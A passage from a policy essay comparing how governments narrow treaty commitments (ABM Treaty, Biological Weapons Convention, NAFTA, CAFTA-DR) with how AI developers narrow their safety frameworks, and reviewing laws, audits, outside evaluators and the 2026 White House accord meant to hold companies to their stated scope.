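It can be hard to tell whether even a single revision weakens or strengthens a commitment. Version 3.0 dropped the pause, but it also introduced reports covering some models used only inside Anthropic and committed the company to a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund point out that it reversed the starting point for future protections. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors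 do so or if it has a clear lead. The policy therefore no longer favours caution when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

A party's stated reasons are more convincing if they rest on something it has learned since making the promise. Anthropic's experience with its security standards meets that test better than its appeal to competition, because it already had competitors in 2023. The party should also act consistently with its reasons elsewhere. Williams and Freund argue that if the main problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that would slow everyone. They think it has done less than its own argument calls for, though they acknowledge the difficult political climate.

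Consistency is probably the most useful sign, because outsiders can often check it without knowing anyone's motives. A company that publishes a safety report for one model but withholds one for a more capable model needs to explain why. A government should be willing to let its rivals interpret a treaty the same way it does.

The American missile defence programme did poorly by this standard even after Congress held it to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each proposed test. The unit approved devices that could not work as missile defence components, usually because they had too little power or some other built-in limit. It applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and an outside observer could not necessarily see the limits. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would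 have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

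## Tools that hold a treaty to its agreed scope

The Defense Department's lawyers decided alone, under secret rules, which missile defence tests the ABM Treaty allowed. Many treaties contain tools meant to stop one party from settling such questions by itself. Drafters can define what a treaty covers so that relabelling an item doesn't exempt it, and they can have all the parties jointly, or outside arbitrators, decide what the text means.

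### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bars parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the type and the amount. Diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion, and the convention uses it instead of a list of banned germs.

A purpose test avoids a problem with numerical thresholds, which can cover too much or too little. The missile regime's limits on payload and range caught slow drones that nobody had been thinking about, and a computation threshold can miss a dangerous AI model that a developer trained efficiently. Under the purpose test in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it will have trouble naming a peaceful use for several tonnes. A scientist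 who builds a virus that did not exist in 1972 cannot argue that the drafters left it out.

However, a party can relabel the purpose instead of the agent. Research on defences against disease requires dangerous germs, so a weapons programme can pass for a vaccine programme. After joining the convention, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme, much of it in institutes that officially did civilian research. When anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

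The convention has no inspectors to check compliance. States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add verification but could not agree on one, as the University of Bradford's *Background Brief 2* explains. Although the definition is very hard to narrow on paper, a government that secretly ignores it may therefore go undetected for years.

### Recording what the convention covers

The parties to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention meet about every five years to review how it is working, and Article XII requires them to take new science and technology into account. Delegates normally go through the convention article by article and record "additional understandings". Under the official definition, quoted in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), an understanding either interprets a provision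 or recommends how to carry it out.

In 1986 the review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention recorded that the treaty covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones, and synthetic versions of natural toxins. After that, a government could hardly claim that a toxin it had made by chemistry was not biological. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, and in 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add it. The conference that year instead reaffirmed that use already violates the convention, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The parties thus closed a possible gap without sending an amendment to their parliaments.

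These understandings carry weight because the parties adopt them by consensus. The International Law Commission considers that a conference decision can count as a later agreement about a treaty's meaning if it expresses the parties' agreement in substance. The understanding about use is therefore better evidence of a shared meaning than the 2021 decision on chemicals for law enforcement, which ten governments voted against.

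But a single delegation can block a consensus. In 2001 a dispute over the failed verification protocol became so bitter that the parties suspended the review conference for almost a year. When they met again, they could not agree on an article-by-article review. The next conference was in 2006, so the parties went ten years without new understandings of this kind.

Delegates sometimes reach consensus by leaving out the most serious problems. Revill and colleagues report that the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, in 1980, put off discussing the Sverdlovsk outbreak until it had agreed on its declaration, and that the 1996 conference omitted Iraq's admission that it had violated the convention. Delegates can agree fairly easily that the convention covers all new biology, because they accuse nobody by saying so. Revill and colleagues also find that the conferences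 have never examined the new science in depth, although Article XII requires them to consider it.

The parties are trying to fix this. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that the parties decided at their 2022 conference to develop new mechanisms and asked a working group to recommend how. Under one proposed mechanism, the parties would receive a report on science every year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made progress on this in August 2026 but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials. The group then had five negotiating days left before it was due to report to the next review conference, in 2027.

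### A private commission for two governments

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about the ABM Treaty and a companion agreement on offensive missiles. Each government sent a commissioner and a team of experts to regular sessions in Geneva. They met in private, and every decision needed the agreement of both sides.

One of their successes concerned the phrase "tested in an ABM mode". The treaty banned such tests of air-defence equipment, because a country could otherwise build a missile defence and call it a defence against aircraft. But it did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 American observers saw a radar from a Soviet air-defence system apparently following ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviets said they had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and pointed out that the treaty allowed them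 to use such radars for safety and measurement at test ranges. The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised the matter.

On 1 November 1978 the Standing Consultative Commission adopted an agreed statement on what the phrase meant. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* added for the American side that a missile merely passing through the view of certain radars would not count as tracking. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* used the same words for the Soviet side. Both said that the Commission should take up any future doubts about particular radars.

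Doubts did arise, and in June 1985 the Standing Consultative Commission added a rule that neither country would launch ballistic missiles towards an ABM test range, or fire ABM interceptors there, while air-defence equipment at the range was operating. Observers would then not have to guess what the equipment was doing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that the two sides signed the rule during a two-month session.

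The Commission had much less success with the radar near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because radars further inside could help guide a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was deep in Siberia. In August 1988 the U.S. government said it had been pressing Moscow about the radar for more than five years, in the Commission and elsewhere, and that the only remedy was to dismantle it. The USSR delegation replied the next day that the station was for tracking objects in space and was outside the treaty. It also complained that the Americans were demanding the demolition of a radar station "which does not yet exist" and wanted to discuss nothing else.

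Washington was not looking for a compromise. Its negotiating instructions, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, required the Soviets to knock down the buildings and blow up the foundations. A meeting in Geneva to review the treaty ended without agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States was considering whether to declare a material breach.

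In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to take it down. The Commission deserves little credit for this, since the Soviet position changed when Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington. A definition had been enough in 1978 because both sides could accept the same rule for their own radars. This dispute was about the purpose of a particular building, which a definition could not settle, and the Soviet Union would have to destroy the building if it lost.

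Privacy probably helped with the earlier dispute, because the Soviets could stop using the radar without admitting anything in public. But it also kept information from other governments. A British minister who was asked in the House of Lords in 1986 how Moscow had answered the complaint about Krasnoyarsk replied that the Commission's proceedings were confidential (Hansard 1986). Privacy also hid what American officials had told the Soviets in the Commission about testing in space. And the Commission had no power to stop McFarlane from announcing the new reading of the ABM Treaty four months after its own June 1985 understanding.

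### Three trade ministers interpret NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994 to 2020, allowed a company from Canada, Mexico or the United States to sue either of the other two governments before private arbitrators. Article 1105 required each government to treat these companies' investments in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment". If arbitrators misread the treaty, the three countries' trade ministers, acting as the Free Trade Commission, could issue an interpretation that bound every tribunal.

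Pope & Talbot, an American timber company with sawmills in Canada, sued the Canadian government in 1999 over export quotas for lumber. The officials who ran the quotas then threatened to cut the company's quota, demanded large numbers of documents, citing policy reasons that did not exist, and misinformed their own minister about the company's conduct. On 10 April 2001 the three arbitrators found that Canada had breached Article 1105. They read "fair and equitable treatment" as a separate duty that went beyond the requirements of international law.

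Sixteen weeks later, on 31 July, the ministers of the NAFTA Free Trade Commission issued a note declaring that Article 1105 required only the minimum treatment of foreigners under *customary* international law, and that fair and equitable treatment added nothing to this. Customary law is the part of international law made up of rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires it. Canada argued that the customary standard dated from a case of the 1920s and that a government breached it only by egregious conduct. If Canada was right, the note made Article 1105 much less useful to investors without changing the treaty's text.

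The arbitrators had ruled against Canada but still had to set the damages. Canada had since helped to issue the note, which interpreted the article it had lost on, and now wanted them to apply that interpretation. They asked whether this made Canada a judge in its own case. Canada replied that the note only stated what the article had always meant, and that a tribunal had no right to question the note.

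The arbitrators rejected the second claim. NAFTA required each country to approve an amendment through its own legal procedures, so a tribunal had to check that an "interpretation" was not actually an amendment. They also asked for the treaty's drafts. Canada's lawyer had told them in 2000 that he had been unable to find any, but in April 2002 Canada produced about 1,500 pages, including more than 40 drafts. No draft of the article used "customary" to qualify "international law". The arbitrators wrote in the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002) that if they had to choose, they would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation.

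The arbitrators did not have to choose, because when they accepted the note as a binding interpretation and applied it to their earlier finding, they concluded that the officials' behaviour had been egregious enough to breach even Canada's version of the duty. Canada had to pay about US$527,000 on an original claim of $500 million, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*.

There is a good case that the ministers restored the treaty's scope after the arbitrators had widened it. All three parties agreed on the note, whereas the United States had no such agreement for its reading of the ABM Treaty. The arbitrators had admitted that their reading went against the wording of Article 1105, since something "included" in international law would not normally go beyond it. IISD (2001), a research institute that works on sustainable development, welcomed the note because it seemed to repair the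 article's main problem.

But the ministers did more than reject the arbitrators' reading, which they could have done by saying only that fair treatment was part of international law. They also limited the standard to customary international law. Brower argues in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment of NAFTA* that this limit changed part of the article, though he notes that tribunals and observers were divided on the question. Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, also called the note an amendment, in an opinion that another company submitted in its own NAFTA case.

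The note was also hard to reconcile with Article 1103, which required each government to treat NAFTA investors at least as well as investors from other countries. Some of the three governments' treaties with other countries promised fair treatment in addition to what international law required. An investor who lost that protection under Article 1105 might regain it through Article 1103, a result the arbitrators had called absurd.

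A power of joint interpretation works well against one party that wants to narrow a treaty, because the others can refuse, but it gives much less protection when all the parties want a smaller duty. Any of the three NAFTA governments could be sued next, so each had a reason to narrow Article 1105, and the companies that relied on it had no vote. Approval by each country's legislature might have protected those companies, but the ministers avoided it by calling the note an interpretation. The Biden Condition was meant to prevent this kind of avoidance in American law, but only for one treaty.

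### Promises not to lower protection

Governments sometimes worry that a trade partner will attract business by weakening its protections for workers or the environment. Many trade agreements therefore contain promises not to do this. Some of these promises cover the laws themselves, while others cover their enforcement.

The Dominican Republic–Central America free trade agreement (CAFTA-DR) contains both a weak promise and a firmer one on labour law. Its seven members, including the United States, promised only to "strive" not to weaken their labour laws, and a member could not take another to arbitration over that promise. Under the firmer promise, a member must not fail to enforce its labour laws effectively, through a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", in a way that affects trade. The agreement has a similar clause for environmental law.

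In 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not protecting workers who organised. The United States asked for an arbitration panel in August 2011. It was the first labour case the United States had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*. The two governments then suspended the case while they negotiated an enforcement plan, which Guatemala did not fully carry out. After the case resumed, one of the arbitrators resigned. The panel finished in June 2017.

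Guatemala and the United States disagreed over the scope of the words "in a manner affecting trade". Guatemala said the United States had to show an actual change in prices or the flow of goods, and that trade among all seven members had to be affected. The United States said it was enough that poor enforcement changed the conditions of competition.

The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017) rejects Guatemala's version. An employer that saves money by ignoring labour law may keep the savings as profit instead of lowering its prices. Even if prices did fall, a change in exchange rates or material costs could hide the effect, and a complaining government cannot force a foreign company to disclose its accounts. The panel required only that the failure to enforce labour law gave "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the members. It did not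 need a precise figure and was willing to infer the advantage from the circumstances. But it would not assume an advantage, because the effect of a failure might be too brief, local or small to create one.

The United States lost its labor case against Guatemala on this test. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders for 74 workers at eight worksites, but that the United States had not proved these failures formed a course of inaction that affected trade, according to a passage reprinted in a trade law blog post, *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017). The American trade representative's office said the panel had "incorrectly concluded" this, according to *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect* in Inside U.S. Trade.

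*Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) describes the panel's reading as relatively narrow and notes that many other trade agreements use similar words. The reading is easier to defend than the result, because the drafters did limit the promise to failures that affect trade, and a panel that ignored those words would have widened it. The panel was also closer to the American position than to Guatemala's. Still, it is hard to see what the clause was for if a government could ignore its own courts at eight worksites, several in export-related businesses, without breaching it.

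The United States negotiated stronger wording in the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020. Under that agreement, a panel must presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade or investment unless the accused government proves otherwise. Guatemala is not a party to it, so its own promise did not change.

A clause that requires a government to enforce its own laws also leaves it free to change them. Under CAFTA-DR, a government could repeal an inconvenient labour law, and the other members could then cite only its promise to strive to protect labour rights. California's law similarly lets AI developers change the safety frameworks it requires them to follow.

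### Who decides, how fast, and with what effect

| Tool | Who decides | How fast | Does the result bind? | Can a party escape by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandings on biological weapons | All parties, by consensus | At conferences about five years apart | As strong evidence of the shared meaning, but no body enforces it | Yes, on three months' notice, if it says its supreme interests are at risk |
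| Standing Consultative Commission | Two governments, in private | About five years from the first radar tests to a definition | Yes, once both agree | Yes, on six months' notice, if it says its supreme interests are at risk |
| NAFTA interpretation | Three trade ministers | 16 weeks after the award | Yes, on every tribunal | Yes, on six months' notice |
| CAFTA-DR labour panel | Three arbitrators | Nearly six years from the American request | Yes, on the two governments in the dispute | Yes, on six months' notice |

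The fastest decision came from three ministers whose own governments stood to gain from it. The arbitrators in the Guatemala case were independent, but workers got their decision nine years after the unions complained. The governments caused part of that delay by stopping the case to negotiate, but a body that hears evidence from both sides also needs more time than three officials who already agree.

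A party can leave any of these treaties, but the consequences differ. A country that left CAFTA-DR to avoid a labour ruling would give up trade privileges worth far more to it than the right to ignore a few court orders. A country that left the Biological Weapons Convention would lose little money, but it would in effect announce that it wanted biological weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would still forbid it to use them. No country has ever left that convention. But the United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted to deploy what the treaty banned, and Japan left the whaling convention after losing in court.

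A tool that holds a treaty to its agreed scope can be better than no tool even if it drives a party out of the treaty. When a party leaves, the others know that it is no longer bound, and they can respond. That is harder when a party stays, interprets the treaty to cover less, and claims to be keeping it.

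## Tools that hold a company to its stated scope

When a government interprets a treaty narrowly, the other parties may object, retaliate or go to arbitration. An AI company that interprets its own safety framework narrowly has usually faced only criticism, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now make some developers answer to a regulator as well.

How much these laws help depends on how a company narrows its framework. It can reinterpret a clause without changing the wording, or change the wording without telling readers what changed. It can also write a minimal framework for the regulator and keep its more demanding promises in a document the regulator cannot enforce.

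### California's Senate Bill 53

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and publish any "material modification" with a justification within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a violation can cost up to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation.

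The drafters closed some easy loopholes. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so it can't avoid coverage by moving its models to a small subsidiary. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't reset it by calling a model an update.

Reinterpreting a framework is harder to catch than changing its text. A company that decides a clause requires less than people thought, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, has not modified its framework, so the 30-day rule does not apply. The company must still comply with the framework, and a court could decide that the clause required more, but only after the release and only if the attorney general sued. The act also bans materially misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The exception would not excuse a failure to comply, but it would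 protect a company that wrongly claimed to be complying, if its reading was plausible.

The act handles silent edits somewhat better, because the developer has to publish the new text. However, Zhu points out that the act never defines "material modification", and the developer is the first to judge what is material. Meta might have said that deleting "match or" was not material. Even when everyone agrees that a revision is material, the company only has to justify it, and it could justify forty edits with one paragraph about evolving threats.

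The act mostly allows thin frameworks. A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds and the risks of using its models internally, but the act hardly limits what that approach can be. A developer can therefore publish a modest framework for the state and a better voluntary policy for everyone else, as critics say Anthropic has done. The law still partly covers the voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed in that policy to be running a test it had stopped running, the claim could be illegal, but a promise about what it will do next year is much harder to prove false.

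The act also makes it harder to avoid disclosure by relabelling a release. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so calling a public release "experimental" would not be enough to avoid publishing the summary. The act exempts releases whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, and a company might try to claim this exemption for a public trial. A summary is also required for a "substantially modified" version of an old model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company could therefore publish fewer summaries by counting fewer modifications as substantial.

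From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of "frontier model", which could otherwise become outdated. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The legislature would still have to enact any change.

### The European code and the newer state laws

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the act itself, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

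A signatory to the code must write a changelog for every update to its framework, with a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the framework changed. Within five business days of confirming the update, it must give the EU's AI Office the full, unredacted text. In 2025 Meta, which declined to sign the code, replaced its framework with a different file under the same version number. A signatory that did this would break these rules.

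A vague changelog might still pass. Zhu found that itemised and narrative accounts differed by only eight percentage points in how much they left out, which could be chance with so few revisions. But the AI Office can compare the two versions of the framework itself. The public may not be able to, because signatories have to publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks, and only when this is needed to reduce risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

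The code contains a rule against narrow readings, similar to the "object and purpose" rule in treaty law. Signatories agree to interpret the code's commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The rule does not cover a company's own framework, but a company that reads its framework as requiring no test may still have to run one under the code. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and give reasons for any lapses. Because they assess themselves, a company that sincerely believes its new reading will find no lapse to explain.

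The code does the most to prevent documents with little substance. In its framework, a company has to justify its criteria for accepting a risk, outline the safeguards for each level of risk, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", and a company that disputes what that means will have to do so with the AI Office.

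New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's act closely, so it has similar gaps, although its maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The office's staff could at least question a surprising interpretation without going to court. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but they will miss all three routes to narrowing if auditors check a company's conduct only against its current framework, as the company reads it.

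| Law | New reading of the same words | Silent edit | Thin framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the attorney general sues and wins | New text is public, but the company need not list the changes | Mostly allowed |
| EU code | Partly, because the code has duties of its own | Visible to the AI Office, less so to the public | Limited by minimum contents |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California, with an office that can ask questions | Much as in California | Mostly allowed |
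| Illinois, from 2028 | If auditors may reject the company's reading | If auditors compare versions | If auditors have a standard of their own |

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would be a good test of California's law, but the state has not publicly resolved it. The fine may not worry a large developer much. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation at the time, which was $730 billion. A lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine, because the company might have to hand over the drafts and emails showing what its staff had thought the clause meant.

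### A duty to list each change

Zhu argues that California and the EU ask for the wrong thing when they ask companies to justify changes to a framework, because readers also need to know what changed. Zhu proposes that any company required to publish a revision should also have to list every material change to a commitment. If each entry also gave the direction of the change, the entry for Meta's missing words might have read: "Scope, narrower. The framework no longer covers models that only equal the most advanced ones."

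An entry like that takes a minute to write and is hard to make vague. The authorities can also check it. If a developer listed a weakened promise as a clarification, it would be making a specific public claim about how it manages risk, and in California that claim could be illegal if it was materially misleading.

But the company would still decide what to put on the list. It might overlook a change or decide that one was too small to count. A redline shows every edit, but it doesn't distinguish the ones that matter. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, only 5 of the 61 commitments that Zhu traced changed materially. A reader of the redline would have to examine the other edits too to find those five. A company that wanted to hide a deletion could surround it with many harmless rewordings.

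A list of changes and a redline work better together. The list shows readers which changes the company considers important, and anyone who doubts it can check it against the redline. But neither would have exposed OpenAI's reading of its autonomy clause, because no words had changed. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to require companies to list any new interpretation that narrows a commitment.

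A company that knows it will have to publish the word "narrower" next to a change may write vaguer promises from the start, so that it never needs to narrow them. Minimum contents like those in the EU code would limit this but can't prevent it.

### Reviewers and outside monitors

Lists and redlines concern a framework's text, but checking whether a company follows the framework requires access to its internal records. In a third-party compliance review, an outside organisation compares the framework with evidence such as test results, security logs and staff interviews, and reports whether the company kept its commitments. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 promised such a review roughly once a year, to cover whether the company had followed its procedures but not whether the outcomes were good.

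To catch relabelling, a reviewer needs the names of all the company's releases and its reason for leaving any out of the count of new models. In the invented example of ten releases a year, the company tested all three models it counted as new, so a reviewer who asked only about those three would find nothing wrong.

Reviewers' independence is also a problem, since the company usually chooses and pays them. Gallagher adds that an audit is of little use if the standard has little substance. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because in her view Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has begun developing ways to audit AI companies, but it can't supply the missing standards.

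Gallagher's model is American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that companies must follow in their accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued against fixing detailed standards in law while the technology is changing so fast. That is a reason not to have legislators write the tests, but it is a much weaker objection to an expert body that can revise them every year.

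Outsiders can also watch the documents without anyone's permission. The Midas Project's site, Watchtower, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu notes that Watchtower can detect a change within days, while an academic study may take a year, but that the site does not measure how much goes undisclosed.

A monitor has to be able to prove that a document changed, so Zhu stored every framework with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash. If a regulator recorded each framework's hash on the day the framework was published, a company could not later swap the file and claim that it had never changed.

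Watchtower has access only to public information and can't make a company respond. The Midas Project is also a campaigning group, so companies can dismiss its findings as partisan. Its complaints have still led OpenAI and Google to explain publicly how they interpret their own rules.

### Rulings before release

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the autonomy condition, and Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes. California's courts could rule only after the model came out, when people would already have been using it for months.

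A procedure in American tax law would suit this problem. A taxpayer who plans an unusual transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service how it will tax the transaction. The answer generally binds the agency for that taxpayer, and the agency publishes it with the names removed. With a similar procedure, OpenAI could have asked in January 2026 whether a model with High hacking ability needed misalignment safeguards if nobody had shown that the model could work alone for long.

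A regulator's ruling on what a pledge covers would have to come quickly, for example within fourteen days, because developers now release models every few weeks. The company could follow the stricter reading until then. A company that expected to lose would not ask for a ruling, so critics or the company's own employees would also need a way to request one. The regulator would also need staff who understood the models well enough to answer, and few governments have such staff.

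*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests principles for a federal law. Mathur reports that the law would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. An official with that power would have to decide what the rules meant before the model shipped.

### What happened to companies that rewrote their privacy promises

American regulators have dealt before with promises that companies wrote themselves. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, told customers in its privacy policy that it would not rent out their personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers. It then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had given their details under the old one.

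In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that Gateway's rentals were deceptive, because the company had promised not to make them, and that its retroactive change was unfair. Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing not to apply material policy changes to information it already held unless customers consented.

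The sum was tiny, but breaking an FTC order can be expensive. In 2011 the commission accused Facebook of making public some information that its users had chosen to keep private, and Facebook settled on similar terms. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order.

The FTC extended the principle to AI in February 2024, when it warned that it might be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data to train AI and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. A company may change its privacy policy for the future, but it can't quietly apply the new policy to data it obtained under the old one.

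Safety frameworks don't fit this rule neatly. A customer who gives a company an address in return for a promise of privacy has relied on the promise, and the company still has the address. A person whom a future AI model might harm has usually given the developer nothing, and may never have heard of its framework. The FTC would have to show that the safety promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. It might be able to show this for a business that chose a model because of its developer's safety policy, but is unlikely to show it for the general public.

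A developer could still use the idea behind the rule by promising that each model will stay under the framework in force when its training began, unless a newer version is stricter. It could then revise its promises for later models, but it could not loosen an inconvenient threshold partway through a training run.

Investors may also have a claim. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Scripps News reports, and American securities law lets shareholders sue a listed company over material statements that mislead them. Courts tend to dismiss such suits when the statement was only a vague aspiration, such as a company's claim that it "takes safety seriously". A false claim to have run a particular test is more likely to support a suit.

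### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building outside Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. For years, clothing brands had promised safe factories in codes of conduct that they wrote and monitored themselves. Within weeks of the collapse, many of them signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

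The Accord was a contract, so the unions could enforce it. If a brand and a union disagreed, a committee with equal numbers from each side tried to settle the dispute, and after that either party could take it to binding arbitration. If a brand ignored the award, the union could ask the courts in the brand's home country to enforce it under the 1958 New York Convention, which covers foreign arbitration awards.

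The contract also defined which factories it covered in a way that was easy to check. It applied to all the Bangladeshi factories that supplied a signatory brand, and sorted them by their share of that brand's production. Factories that together made at least about 65 per cent of the brand's volume had to accept inspections and repairs, and a core group that made at least about 30 per cent also had to accept fire safety training. A brand could hardly remove its main factory from the programme by calling it an occasional supplier, because the order book would show otherwise.

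In 2016 the unions brought two cases against brands whose names remain confidential. They said the brands had failed to make their suppliers repair dangerous factories on time, and had not negotiated prices that made the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the tribunal should not hear the claims. It rejected that argument in September 2017, and both brands settled within a few months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

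By the time the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had fixed over 80 per cent of the hazards that inspectors had originally found. Arbitration doesn't account for all of these repairs, because inspectors also published their findings and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The arbitration cases were slow and costly, and because they settled, the tribunal never ruled on what the duties required. Walmart and Gap had stayed out of the Accord, partly because of its legal risks, and set up a scheme with weaker enforcement.

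For AI developers, the hard part would be finding someone to fill the unions' role. Garment workers had organisations that could sign a contract and pay lawyers, but most people at risk from an AI model have no such organisation. A government could sign on their behalf, or a group of developers could sign with one another and let an independent body bring claims. Either arrangement would give someone outside the company the right to dispute its account of what was agreed.

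### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains no such right. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to control its models' risks, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

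In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If it designs its monitoring system to review one conversation in a hundred, and the system does, the auditor can report that the monitoring is operating as intended. The companies also promise that their models will not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", which leaves room to argue afterwards about what was intended.

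The meaning of "independent" is also worth watching. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

Even the accord's title could cause trouble. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. If the definition covered only systems far beyond today's, a company might claim that the accord did not yet apply to anything. That argument would be weak, because the promises themselves refer to "frontier models".

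In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to embedding a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the pledge.

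This could deal with several of the problems above, because someone who works inside the company can see which models it has left out of its tests and ask why before the release. The pledge has already had some effect at Anthropic, where evaluators have started work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, which agreed in October to assess the company, published a finding in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

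How the phrase "employee-like" is applied will need monitoring, because employees differ greatly in what they can see. A company could meet the wording by giving evaluators the access of a new marketing recruit rather than that of a senior engineer on the training team. The promise to let evaluators verify "commitments" should also specify whose interpretation they use. If Anthropic and an evaluator read a clause differently, the evaluator needs to be free to publish the disagreement.

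Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those officials have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. An evaluator working inside a company under a voluntary pledge may have to consider whether the company will renew the invitation.

### A fourteen-day wait

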